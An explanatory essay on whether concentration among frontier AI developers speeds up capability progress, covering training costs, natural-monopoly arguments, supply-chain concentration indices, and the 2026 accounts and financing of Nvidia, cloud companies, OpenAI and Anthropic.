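# Does market concentration in frontier AI speed up capability development?

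## What is the argument that concentrated AI markets speed up progress?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the cost of training them has risen steeply. Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms hold most of it, and they usually worry about how concentration affects prices. In AI, having few developers could also make capability (what a model can do, not how safely it does it) grow faster or slower.

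Some writers think AI capability grows faster in concentrated markets, because firms with market power earn large profits and can put them into bigger training runs. People who work on AI safety commonly think that competing developers push one another to move faster, so having fewer of them would slow progress. The disagreement matters for competition policy because breaking up a dominant developer would slow AI progress if the first view is right and speed it up if the second is.

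### What a frontier model costs

A language model begins as a large network of numerical parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer then trains the model further on chosen examples and on tasks where good results are rewarded. All this training requires large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months. People in the field call the chips, data centers and electricity "compute."

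The developer pays for training before the first customer asks a question, and pays the same whether the model goes on to answer a thousand questions or a trillion. That makes training a fixed cost. The marginal cost is the cost of answering one more query, which is a little chip time and power. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, cited an estimate of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the computing cost of a ChatGPT conversation at a few cents. Both figures are old and the sums are now far larger, but the shape of the costs has lasted. (Marginal costs have risen in one respect: many newer models work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.)

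The average cost of an answer is the fixed cost divided by the number of answers sold, plus the marginal cost. If training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent, a developer that sells a billion answers has an average cost of $1.01, while one that sells a hundred billion has an average cost of two cents. The larger developer could charge about a fiftieth of the smaller one's average cost and still break even. For this reason, Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

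The fixed cost keeps rising because more compute has meant more capability. Scaling laws are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the prediction error by roughly the same percentage, so steady improvement requires repeatedly multiplying the budget. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that training compute for leading models had grown about 4.1 times a year over fifteen years, while spending on it had grown about 3.1 times a year because chips were getting cheaper. At that rate, spending grows about thirtyfold in three years. The paper also pointed out that scaling laws make such spending easier to justify, because a company has some idea beforehand of what the money will buy.

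### Market power and monopoly rent

A firm has market power when it can keep its price above marginal cost without losing its customers to a rival. Every developer needs some margin above marginal cost to recover its training costs, so a high markup on each query does not prove that a firm is earning excess profit. Monopoly rent is profit above what competition would allow, and calculating it requires subtracting training costs, including a normal return to investors.

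Competition can eliminate the profit margin. If two developers sell nearly identical models and compete on price alone, each undercuts the other until the price reaches marginal cost, and neither recovers what it spent on training. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 came close to it, because sixteen labs had by then overtaken the original GPT-4 and many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. They wrote that such a period might end as it did for digital platforms, which went through years of losses before a shake-out left one or a few survivors to collect monopoly rents. The hope of those rents had drawn so many entrants in the first place.

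### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument appeared in an online discussion. In June 2023 an anonymous account called Omega published "Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Conjecture" on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk write. Conjecture was a young safety company that planned to sell AI products. One of the post's criticisms was that Conjecture might contribute to "race dynamics" by drawing investment into the field and by having to train leading models to keep up with competitors.

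One reader asked for evidence that competition speeds up capabilities, and argued that it could slow them down. Training a leading model takes a great deal of capital, and "competing firms dilute available funding across many projects". Rival products, including open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), reduce profit margins. Investors who see less chance of a monopoly invest less and are less willing to wait for a return. The reader did not claim to know which view the evidence supports, and objected mainly to the assumption that competition, racing and faster progress always occur together.

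The comment makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other, about how a given sum is divided (dilution) and how large that sum is (investors' bets). *Resource Allocation Among Competing Innovators*, published in *Management Science*, formally models the first problem, with a profit-seeking funder dividing a limited budget among innovators who may later compete. As the budget grows, the funder may at first do best by backing more of them, as insurance against failure, and later by backing fewer, because several successes would reduce each other's rents. AI developers, though, raise money from many investors, and someone who backs one lab has little reason to protect the rents of another. Investors may well spread money over more labs than a single funder would. But they may also invest more in total, in which case dilution need not make any one project smaller.

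*Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, based a practical proposal on the claim about bets. It noted that OpenAI repeatedly needed money from investors, who would provide it only if they expected OpenAI to charge more than its compute cost. It therefore argued that software that let customers switch easily to a competitor's model would shrink the training runs. One objection is that investors were betting on OpenAI's future models and cared little about whether its current customers could easily leave, in which case easier switching would hardly change OpenAI's cost of capital.

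Vipra and Korinek made the clearest economic version of the argument in September 2023. They argued that a few large firms earning monopoly rents will have more resources than a larger number of firms with thin profits, and so may sooner gather what they need to build the next model. Dominant firms could also negotiate better terms with chip suppliers and skilled staff. Vipra and Korinek presented this as a possibility and did not estimate the size of the effect. The safety discussion in their 2024 revision omits the claim. Between the two versions, the market went from having a single clear leader to having prices that barely covered costs, so a theory that depends on monopoly rents was less applicable.

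### The argument in premises

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence would count against each.

1. Frontier progress needs ever more capital. *Capital and industry*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center campus finished in 2026 at about $45 billion, with one to two years to build it. That is long enough for companies that already own such sites to copy a newcomer's better algorithm and run it at a scale the newcomer cannot match. On the other side, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Following closely is easier than leading, however, since the follower knows what can be done. To refute the premise, labs with little compute would have to reach new capabilities first, and do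 so more than once.

2. Concentration raises developers' profits. This would be false if a few developers dominated the market and still sold at about cost, either because they fought each other hard on price or because someone else in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker, took the margin. Measuring market shares alone cannot settle the matter.

3. Firms reinvest those profits in training. A dominant developer could instead pay its shareholders, buy other companies or spend the money on marketing. It might even prefer to delay a new model that would displace a profitable old one. Evidence of any of these on a large scale, while worthwhile training projects went unfunded, would break the chain here.

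4. Retained profit pays for training sooner, or on a larger scale, than other money would. If investors and lenders are willing to supply the same sum at the same time on the same terms, the run goes ahead whether or not the developer has profits of its own. The premise would therefore fail if loss-making developers regularly trained models as large as those of highly profitable ones, and as early.

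5. So concentration speeds up capability. Even if everything above is true, this follows only if concentration does not take away something else that speeds progress, such as pressure from rivals or the variety of methods that separate teams try. The evidence to look for against it is slower improvement when one developer is far ahead than when several are close together, with the price of compute and the supply of investment roughly the same.

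The argument depends mostly on the premise about retained profit. *Investment and competition over the business lifecycle*, a literature review published by the British government, lists changes in the constraints on investment as one way competition affects how much firms invest. The argument requires such a constraint, where a developer has a training run it thinks worthwhile but can't raise the money for it. Without that constraint, extra profit changes who owns the model but not when it arrives.

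Expected profits can attract investors even when no developer is making a profit. In the comments on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, another forum post, one commenter suggested that competition would greatly lower the value of a small gain in intelligence, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones. The poster replied that investment had been very heavy under the existing level of competition. This is a fair objection to the simple claim that competition leaves AI short of capital. But it does not show how much investment there would have been with fewer competitors, and investors may be paying for the chance of a future monopoly.

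### The safety argument for fewer developers

The opposing argument is that having fewer rivals makes AI development slower and safer. A developer that stops for six months to test its model may lose customers, staff and influence to a rival that does not stop. Each developer knows this, so each hurries, even if all of them would rather go slowly. With fewer rivals, this pressure is weaker and an agreement to slow down needs fewer parties.

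*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a paper about states, draws on a long literature in which competition and externalities (costs that fall on people other than those who cause them) together lead to greater risk-taking. Whoever deploys early collects the gain, while much of the damage from an accident falls on others. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow by themselves, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

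Vipra and Korinek had already granted much of this in the paper that made the argument about profits. They wrote that competition can lead developers to skimp on safety research, and that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology. They noted the view that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. They also noted that a monopolist sells less at a higher price, which could reduce harm if use of the product is harmful. But they cautioned that although some leading companies had promised to put safety first, the profit motive and investments by large technology companies could pull them the other way. They concluded that governments should keep the market open to new entrants and hold the firms in it to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities.

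### Three questions about speed and risk

People who argue about concentration often conflate how fast the leading developer moves, how fast the whole industry moves, and how risky the result is. A textbook model shows how much the answers to these three questions can differ.

Suppose firms with the same marginal cost each choose how much to sell (Cournot competition), and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Let a monopolist's profit before training costs be 100. With n firms, each earns 400/(n + 1)² and the industry earns n times that. Two firms therefore earn about 44 each and 89 together, while four earn 16 each and 64 together. If every firm spends all its profit on one training run, adding a second firm cuts the largest run by more than half but total spending by only a ninth. The case for concentration is thus much stronger for the leader's speed than for the industry's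 total effort. It also depends on how firms compete. If they set prices instead of quantities (Bertrand competition), a second firm would reduce profits to zero.

Total spending is an imperfect measure of how fast the industry advances. Four companies that train four similar models pay four times for much the same knowledge, and a merged company could spend the savings on untried methods. But four companies may also disagree about which method is promising, and one of them may pursue a good method that a single research director would have rejected.

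Risk depends on how developers use their time as well as on how quickly capability grows. A developer with a long lead could train a much larger model than anyone else and still spend months testing it before release. Several developers with less money and similar capabilities could progress more slowly yet release every model untested. The argument that profits from concentration speed up progress and the safety argument that close competition leads to haste could therefore both be correct in the same market.

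## Who earns monopoly profits in the AI supply chain?

The argument's second premise is that concentration raises AI developers' profits. But developers are only one layer of a long supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture chips that other companies design, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centers and rent out computing time. Developers either rent from them or, like Google DeepMind, belong to a company that owns data centers. A firm with market power at any layer can take a share of what customers pay for AI, and a developer that pays a high markup on chips has less money left for training.

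### Concentration at each layer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. American competition agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the index to compare the supply chain's layers as of July 2026.

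| Layer | Shares used | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Usage through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms with 74% between them | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, the largest with about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | One firm's 86% | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
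| EUV lithography machines | ASML's 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu squared the share of every named firm and added the squares. Where a data source grouped small firms together, Akimitsu left out their squares, so the results are lower bounds. In packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished AI chip, TSMC has about 90% of the market, which gives 90², or 8,100. For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, so the figure in the table is the square of that share. For the manufacture of the most advanced processors, there is only a national share, Taiwan's 92%.

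The HHI of 1,149 for models is the least reliable of these figures. It is based on usage in 2026 of OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send queries to many developers' models. The largest provider there had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%. But most people who use ChatGPT don't use OpenRouter, and a count of usage gives a cheap answer the same weight as an expensive one. Spending can be much more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra reported that at the end of 2023 ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's products 30% and Google's 7%. Those shares alone give an HHI of about 2,500. OpenAI's models also powered Microsoft's products, and counting the two companies as one supplier raises the HHI to about 4,800. The market has changed a great deal since then, but revenue in 2026 could still be much more concentrated than usage.

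A high concentration index also doesn't prove high profits. A firm may have a large market share because it is efficient, and it may face customers who can bargain hard. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro for this warning. The companies' accounts are better evidence of their profits.

### Chips, cloud and search

The table below gives results for the quarter ending in September 2026 (October for Nvidia). They come from Nvidia's earnings release, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Alphabet is Google's parent company.

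| Business | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | 36% |
| Rest of Alphabet, mostly search and advertising | $96.9 billion | $29.5 billion | 30% |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –3% |

Of every $100 that customers paid Nvidia, about $25 covered the cost of the goods, $8 covered research, sales and administration, and the other $67 was operating profit. Nvidia owns little of the factory equipment that makes its chips, so a normal return on its capital would account for only a small part of that profit. Some of the rest may be a scarcity premium, which would shrink once supply caught up with demand, even if no rival appeared. An early sign of that may have come in November. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary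 of the company's filing, reported that Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 71–72% for the next quarter, against 74.8% in the quarter just ended. A fall of about three points would still leave most of the margin in place.

Nvidia's accounts also put a ceiling on what the layers above it can earn from its chips. Its cost of goods, which includes manufacturing, packaging and memory, was about $29 billion. Even if its suppliers had had no costs of their own, they could not together have earned more than that on the chips Nvidia sold, and Nvidia's operating profit was over two and a half times as large. TSMC and ASML have fewer rivals than Nvidia has, yet they collect less from each AI chip. (They also sell to other customers, so this says nothing about their total profits.)

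Cloud is a less concentrated market, but its margins are still substantial. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year and its operating profit tripled, which implies that its margin rose from about 24% to 36%. Operating profit is calculated after subtracting depreciation on chips and buildings, but not the return that investors require on the money spent on them. Cloud companies own a lot of both, so their economic rent is smaller than the margin suggests.

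Search is the older and more certain source of monopoly profits. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled nearly 90% of queries. That share alone adds about 8,000 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google's search revenue was $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, far more than Anthropic's total revenue. These profits have little to do with concentration among AI developers, since Google was earning them long before anyone sold access to a language model.

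### The developers' own accounts

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, but its operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion. As Nolan reported, an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing capacity that it had rented on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. (The much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, came mostly from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes and has little to do with selling models.)

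Anthropic's operating loss, at 3% of revenue, suggests that it charges well above marginal cost. Operating expenses include training and research as well as the cost of answering queries, so a developer that sold answers at marginal cost would lose its entire training and research budget every quarter. Anthropic's loss was much smaller than that because its customers paid for nearly all of its current training and research. The near-Bertrand competition that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024 no longer fits this company.

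Rivals have some effect on Anthropic's prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts with new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices reduced its growth by about a tenth.

OpenAI's figures are older. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite expected revenue of more than $13 billion for 2025 and an annualized rate of over $25 billion by March 2026. They attribute frontier developers' significant losses to heavy investment in research and growth, not to earlier models failing to pay off. Anthropic's third quarter fits that account. But a developer that stopped investing would soon have an outdated model to sell, so much of this spending is a recurring cost of staying in the market. A developer's margin over marginal cost includes monopoly rent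 only if it more than covers that spending, too.

### Is model-making a natural monopoly?

Developers might earn far more in future if the market can support only one or two of them. Korinek and Vipra gave several reasons to expect such concentration. One is economies of scale, since a developer can spread training costs over many answers. Another is economies of scope, since adapting a single model to law, medicine and programming costs much less than training a separate model for each. Skilled researchers also prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. And a lab with better internal models can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, this feedback could widen a small lead until no competitor can catch up.

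Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower cost than two, or C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q. Suppose training a model costs F and each answer costs c. One firm then spends F + cQ to supply Q answers, while two firms together spend 2F + cQ. By this test AI models are always a natural monopoly, however small F is, because a second firm has to pay for training again.

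Whether a second firm enters anyway depends on how F compares with the profit available. In the earlier Cournot example, where a monopolist earned 100 before training costs, the market can support five firms if training costs each of them 10. If training costs each firm 40, it can support only two. But if the market also quadruples in size, it can still support five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would grow faster.

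Goldstein and Salib think the market is growing faster than the cost of training. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that answering ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue. On those numbers, several companies could recover their training costs. However, the cost of one training run excludes failed experiments, salaries and work on the next model, and these expenses are large enough that the developers lose money.

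They also compare a developer to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. When the first factory is full, another company may be able to build a second one as cheaply as the first company could. This comparison fits data centers better than models, because a developer that needs to serve more customers can copy its trained model onto more chips for almost nothing, while a new competitor has to train its own.

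The two sides disagree less about user data than they appear to. Legal scholars had warned that a popular model would collect more data from its users, improve, and so attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt problems with checkable answers and rewards the successful attempts. This requires well-designed problems more than a large number of users. Korinek and Vipra had already written that user data was not the main source of quality improvements.

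The history of the field supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. Korinek and Vipra themselves noted that xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding. This shows that the market has stayed open, though only to companies that can raise enough money.

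Goldstein and Salib also observe that models differ. Some customers prefer Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT, and some pay for both. This makes a monopoly less likely. But customers with a preference won't leave over a small difference in price, so several developers can keep their prices above cost and could earn rents without a monopoly.

### How quickly followers catch up

The main argument against lasting monopoly profits is that competitors catch up quickly. Goldstein and Salib say that open-weight developers regularly match the frontier of six months earlier at a fraction of the cost. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which far outperformed GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Training V3 in late 2024 cost just over $5 million, not counting the research that made it possible, while training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Given such competition, they argue, developers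 could charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model could do.

They give two reasons for the low cost. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a follower can spend far less than the leader and train a model that is only somewhat worse.

Falling costs explain less of a follower's savings than they seem to. If costs halve every eight months, waiting three months saves about 23%, and waiting six months saves about 40%. A follower that released an equally good model that soon would still need most of the leader's budget, unless it had a shortcut such as training on the leader's answers. Followers that spend much less and release soon after the leader therefore rely mostly on customers accepting a slightly worse model.

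If the rent on a new model lasts only until an open-weight model can do the same work, a six-month lag gives the leader two quarters to collect it. The total can still be large if the developer earns enough each month. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter, by Akimitsu's count. Anthropic still took in $17 billion in the quarter that began that month, and its revenue grew by 47% over the quarter. The most likely explanation is that customers with difficult or valuable work pay for the newest model, and the leader has released another by the time a follower matches it. A developer that keeps renewing a lead of a few months can earn rents continuously, although it has to pay for a new model each time.

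### A launch that costs $10 million

In an online exchange about Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), one participant used a simple example to show how competition destroys monopoly profits. Five similarly advanced developers each decide whether to sell their model. Starting to sell costs $10 million, for things like a web interface and a team to watch for misuse. A sole seller earns $100 million. If several developers sell, the price falls to the cost of answering a query, and each of them loses its $10 million.

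Every developer would most like to be the only seller, and would prefer no sellers to several. But a market with no sellers is unstable, because any one developer could gain $90 million by starting to sell. A market with five sellers is also unstable, because each would do better by not selling.

Suppose all five developers decide at the same time and reason in the same way. Each enters with a probability p that makes entering worth as much as staying out. The chance that the other four stay out is (1 – p)⁴, so (1 – p)⁴ × $100 million = $10 million, and p is about 44%. No developer sells 6% of the time, exactly one sells 22% of the time, and two or more sell the remaining 72%. On average, the group spends as much on launches as sole sellers earn, so the expected profit from competing for the $100 million monopoly prize is zero.

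The participant who proposed the example doubted that all developers would hold back in practice. A basic launch may cost very little, and customers don't compare products closely, so whoever sells first keeps an advantage. ChatGPT kept its lead with the public even after Claude became as good.

The open-weight lag limits how long the first seller can earn monopoly profits. If the $100 million in the example is a year's monopoly profit and ends when a follower arrives, the first seller recovers its $10 million launch cost in about five weeks. After that cost, it makes $15 million with a three-month lead and $40 million with a six-month lead. If launching cost $30 million instead, it would lose $5 million with a three-month lead and make $20 million with a six-month lead. Whether the leader still profits when followers are fast therefore depends on how much it has to spend to get its lead.

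The example also leaves open why followers enter if doing so reduces the price to cost. Some sell products that differ enough to earn a margin, and others make their money in other markets. Korinek and Vipra explained that Meta could give its Llama models away because it earned most of its revenue from advertising, which free models did not undercut. Such a company can use profits from one market to fund entry that eliminates profits in another.

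### Which rents reach frontier developers

Google DeepMind has the most direct access to monopoly profits. Its parent, Alphabet, earned $40.6 billion in operating profit in one quarter, mostly outside the cloud business, and can spend as much of that on training as it likes. Google also designs its own AI chips, so it avoids part of the markup that other developers pay to Nvidia. Meta can likewise fund training from its advertising profits, though it has more often been a follower than a leader in AI.

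OpenAI and Anthropic get such money indirectly, through investors. Microsoft, whose older businesses include Windows and Office, had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Amazon and Alphabet invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia joined Amazon and SoftBank in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round of February 2026. Investors expect something in return, however, and a developer cannot count on their money as it could on its own profits. Much of Nvidia's profit never comes back to AI developers. In the latest quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, well over Anthropic's entire revenue.

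Goldstein and Salib imagine a distant future in which four AI developers each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it, or $100 billion, as profit. Nvidia's net income in the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, and at that rate it would earn $100 billion in under five months. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the surplus from AI even if model-making stayed competitive. This already resembles the present, although Anthropic's margins are higher than their scenario suggests.

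For a developer without a rich parent company, the concentration that matters most is among its suppliers, because it raises the developer's costs. If an input makes up a share θ of total cost, a 10% rise in its price raises total cost by about θ × 10%. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, but chipmakers need so little that even a steep price increase would hardly affect the cost of training. Chips themselves are a large part of that cost. If Nvidia accepted an operating margin of 20% while its own expenses stayed the same, its prices would fall by almost 60%, and a developer's chip budget would buy about 2.4 times as many chips. That assumes TSMC and the memory makers could produce the extra chips. If they couldn't, developers would save money but get no more compute overall.

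## What pays for frontier training today?

Company accounts can be used to test two of the argument's premises: that frontier progress needs ever more capital, and that firms with large profits put them into training. Until about 2024, the biggest technology companies paid for nearly all their data centers out of their own cash. By mid-2026, their spending had grown to match that cash, and they were selling bonds and shares to keep building. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these companies, so both the cost of building data centers and the rent developers pay are relevant.

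### The cost of training

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. The estimate added the cost of electricity to a share of the chips' price, based on how long the run used them. By this measure, the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The paper projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Goldstein and Salib's rough figure for GPT-5, released in 2025, was already $1 billion.

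The final training run is only part of what a frontier lab spends. Epoch AI used press reports to break down Anthropic's expected 2025 expenses of $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for compute to train models, $2.7 billion for compute to answer customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Revenue was about $4.5 billion, so investors covered more than half of the expenses.

Customers covered much more of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 than in 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based partly on the company's filings, puts compute and infrastructure expenses at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Revenue grew faster, from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion, so these expenses fell from 172% of revenue to 57%. If training had kept its 2025 share of compute spending, about 60%, it would have cost roughly $11 billion in the first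 nine months of 2026. The actual figure is probably lower, because the cost of serving customers rises with sales.

This spending is consistent with the premise that frontier progress needs ever more capital, but financial accounts can't show how much slower progress would have been on a smaller budget.

### How much of a data center is for training?

Capital spending pays for things that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows this spending by the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) growing by a larger percentage each year. It rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $241 billion a year later, then to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, gives a 2026 forecast of over $720 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta alone.

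Only a small part of this capacity trains frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers. If OpenAI split its compute the way Anthropic split its compute spending, research and training used about 6–9% of the world total. A cloud company can therefore double its data centers without the largest training run doubling.

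The frontier developers' share will probably grow. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on an S&P Global study of December 2026, says that Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future business. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about $1 trillion of that, or 40%. So although frontier training uses a small part of today's data centers, the plans for new ones depend heavily on these two developers.

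### When spending overtook cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs but before buying equipment. It is usually larger than profit, because accountants subtract depreciation (the yearly wear on equipment) when they calculate profit, even though no cash leaves the company. A company with $100 billion in profit and $60 billion in depreciation has about $160 billion to spend. But if it needs $60 billion to replace worn-out equipment, only $100 billion is left to pay for growth.

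Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. From the spring of 2023 to the spring of 2026, cash flow grew about 23% a year and capital spending about 70%. The ratio of spending to cash flow rose about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). At that rate, companies that spend about half of their cash flow would be spending roughly all of it two years later. Epoch AI's trend lines for spending and cash flow cross around the third quarter of 2026.

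The date depends on which quarters the trend includes, and Epoch AI gives a range from the second quarter to the fourth. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the actual crossing in the second quarter. The trend also leaves out any extra cash the new data centers will bring in. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026) reported in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* that these companies were starting to show returns on their AI investments, so cash flow may grow faster than it has so far.

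Forecasts moved the other way in the autumn. In August, analysts expected the five companies to spend $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). By December they expected $5.8 trillion, with capital spending exceeding operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028. 金融界 reported that the companies' autumn results led analysts to raise their spending forecasts for those years by $189 billion but their cash-flow forecasts by only $102 billion.

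All five companies are still profitable. They pay for a chip when they buy it but spread its cost over several years in their profit figures, so a fast-growing company can report record profits while spending more cash than it takes in.

### Where the money came from in 2026

The table below compares each company's own cash with the money it raised. The dates for the cloud companies come from Epoch AI's trend. Ehsan's *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (2026) gives the figures for Amazon, Meta's spending plan and the bond sales. The figures for share sales come from FactSet (2026), Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025.

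| Company | Cash from its own business | Outside money |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Covers capital spending until about early 2027 | $31.1 billion of bonds in the first quarter; $84.75 billion of new shares in June |
| Microsoft | Covers capital spending until about the third quarter of 2028 | None needed for capital spending on this trend |
| Amazon | Capital spending takes 94% of it | $52.8 billion net from financing in the first quarter |
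| Meta | Covers capital spending ($125–145 billion in 2026) until about the third quarter of 2027 | A bond sale of about $30 billion; $35 billion of new shares in October |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $13.1 billion against costs of $34 billion in 2025 | $110 billion funding round in February |
| Anthropic | $6.6 billion in nine months, after paying running costs | $95 billion in two private rounds; $81.3 billion share sale in November; up to $42 billion of credit from Broadcom |

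Oracle, the fifth company in Epoch AI's group, already has capital spending above its operating cash flow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reported that the gap was almost $24 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle borrowed $43 billion that year and planned to raise about $40 billion more in debt and shares the following year.

Alphabet and Meta raised money before their capital spending had used up their cash flow. One reason is that they have other uses for cash, such as dividends and stakes in AI developers. FactSet suggests that Alphabet also wanted to sell its shares before OpenAI and Anthropic sold theirs and exhausted investors' demand. A company's outside funding can therefore be much larger than the gap between its capital spending and its cash flow.

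Anthropic's cash flow was positive even though it reported an operating loss for the same nine months, partly because some of its largest costs, such as stock awards and donation matching, used no cash. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Most of the investors' money was therefore still available for future capacity. The November sale added to that reserve, though perhaps by less than the full $81.3 billion, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares, and the company gets nothing from those.

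In OpenAI's reported accounts, by contrast, costs in 2025 were about $21 billion more than revenue, and only investors or lenders could cover the difference.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a company that sells chips or computing time funds its own customer, which spends the money on the seller's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's new shares, and the developer uses the money to buy $10 billion of its chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chipmaker gets $10 billion of shares for chips that cost it about $2.5 billion to make. The developer gets $10 billion of chips, even if it has never earned a profit. The high margins of chip and cloud companies can therefore pay for training by developers that lack them.

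The chips are cheap for the chipmaker only if it couldn't have sold them to someone else. If another customer would have paid cash, the investment costs the chipmaker the full $10 billion. Computing power was scarce in 2026, and Second Order by TKN reported in October that Amazon's cloud business had sold out its capacity into 2028. When supply is fixed, circular financing mostly changes which customers get the chips. That can still speed up frontier progress if the chips go to a frontier developer instead of a bank or a retailer.

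Microsoft and OpenAI are the oldest large example. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 was owed to Microsoft. That is about $17 billion in one year, more than the nearly $14 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by late 2024.

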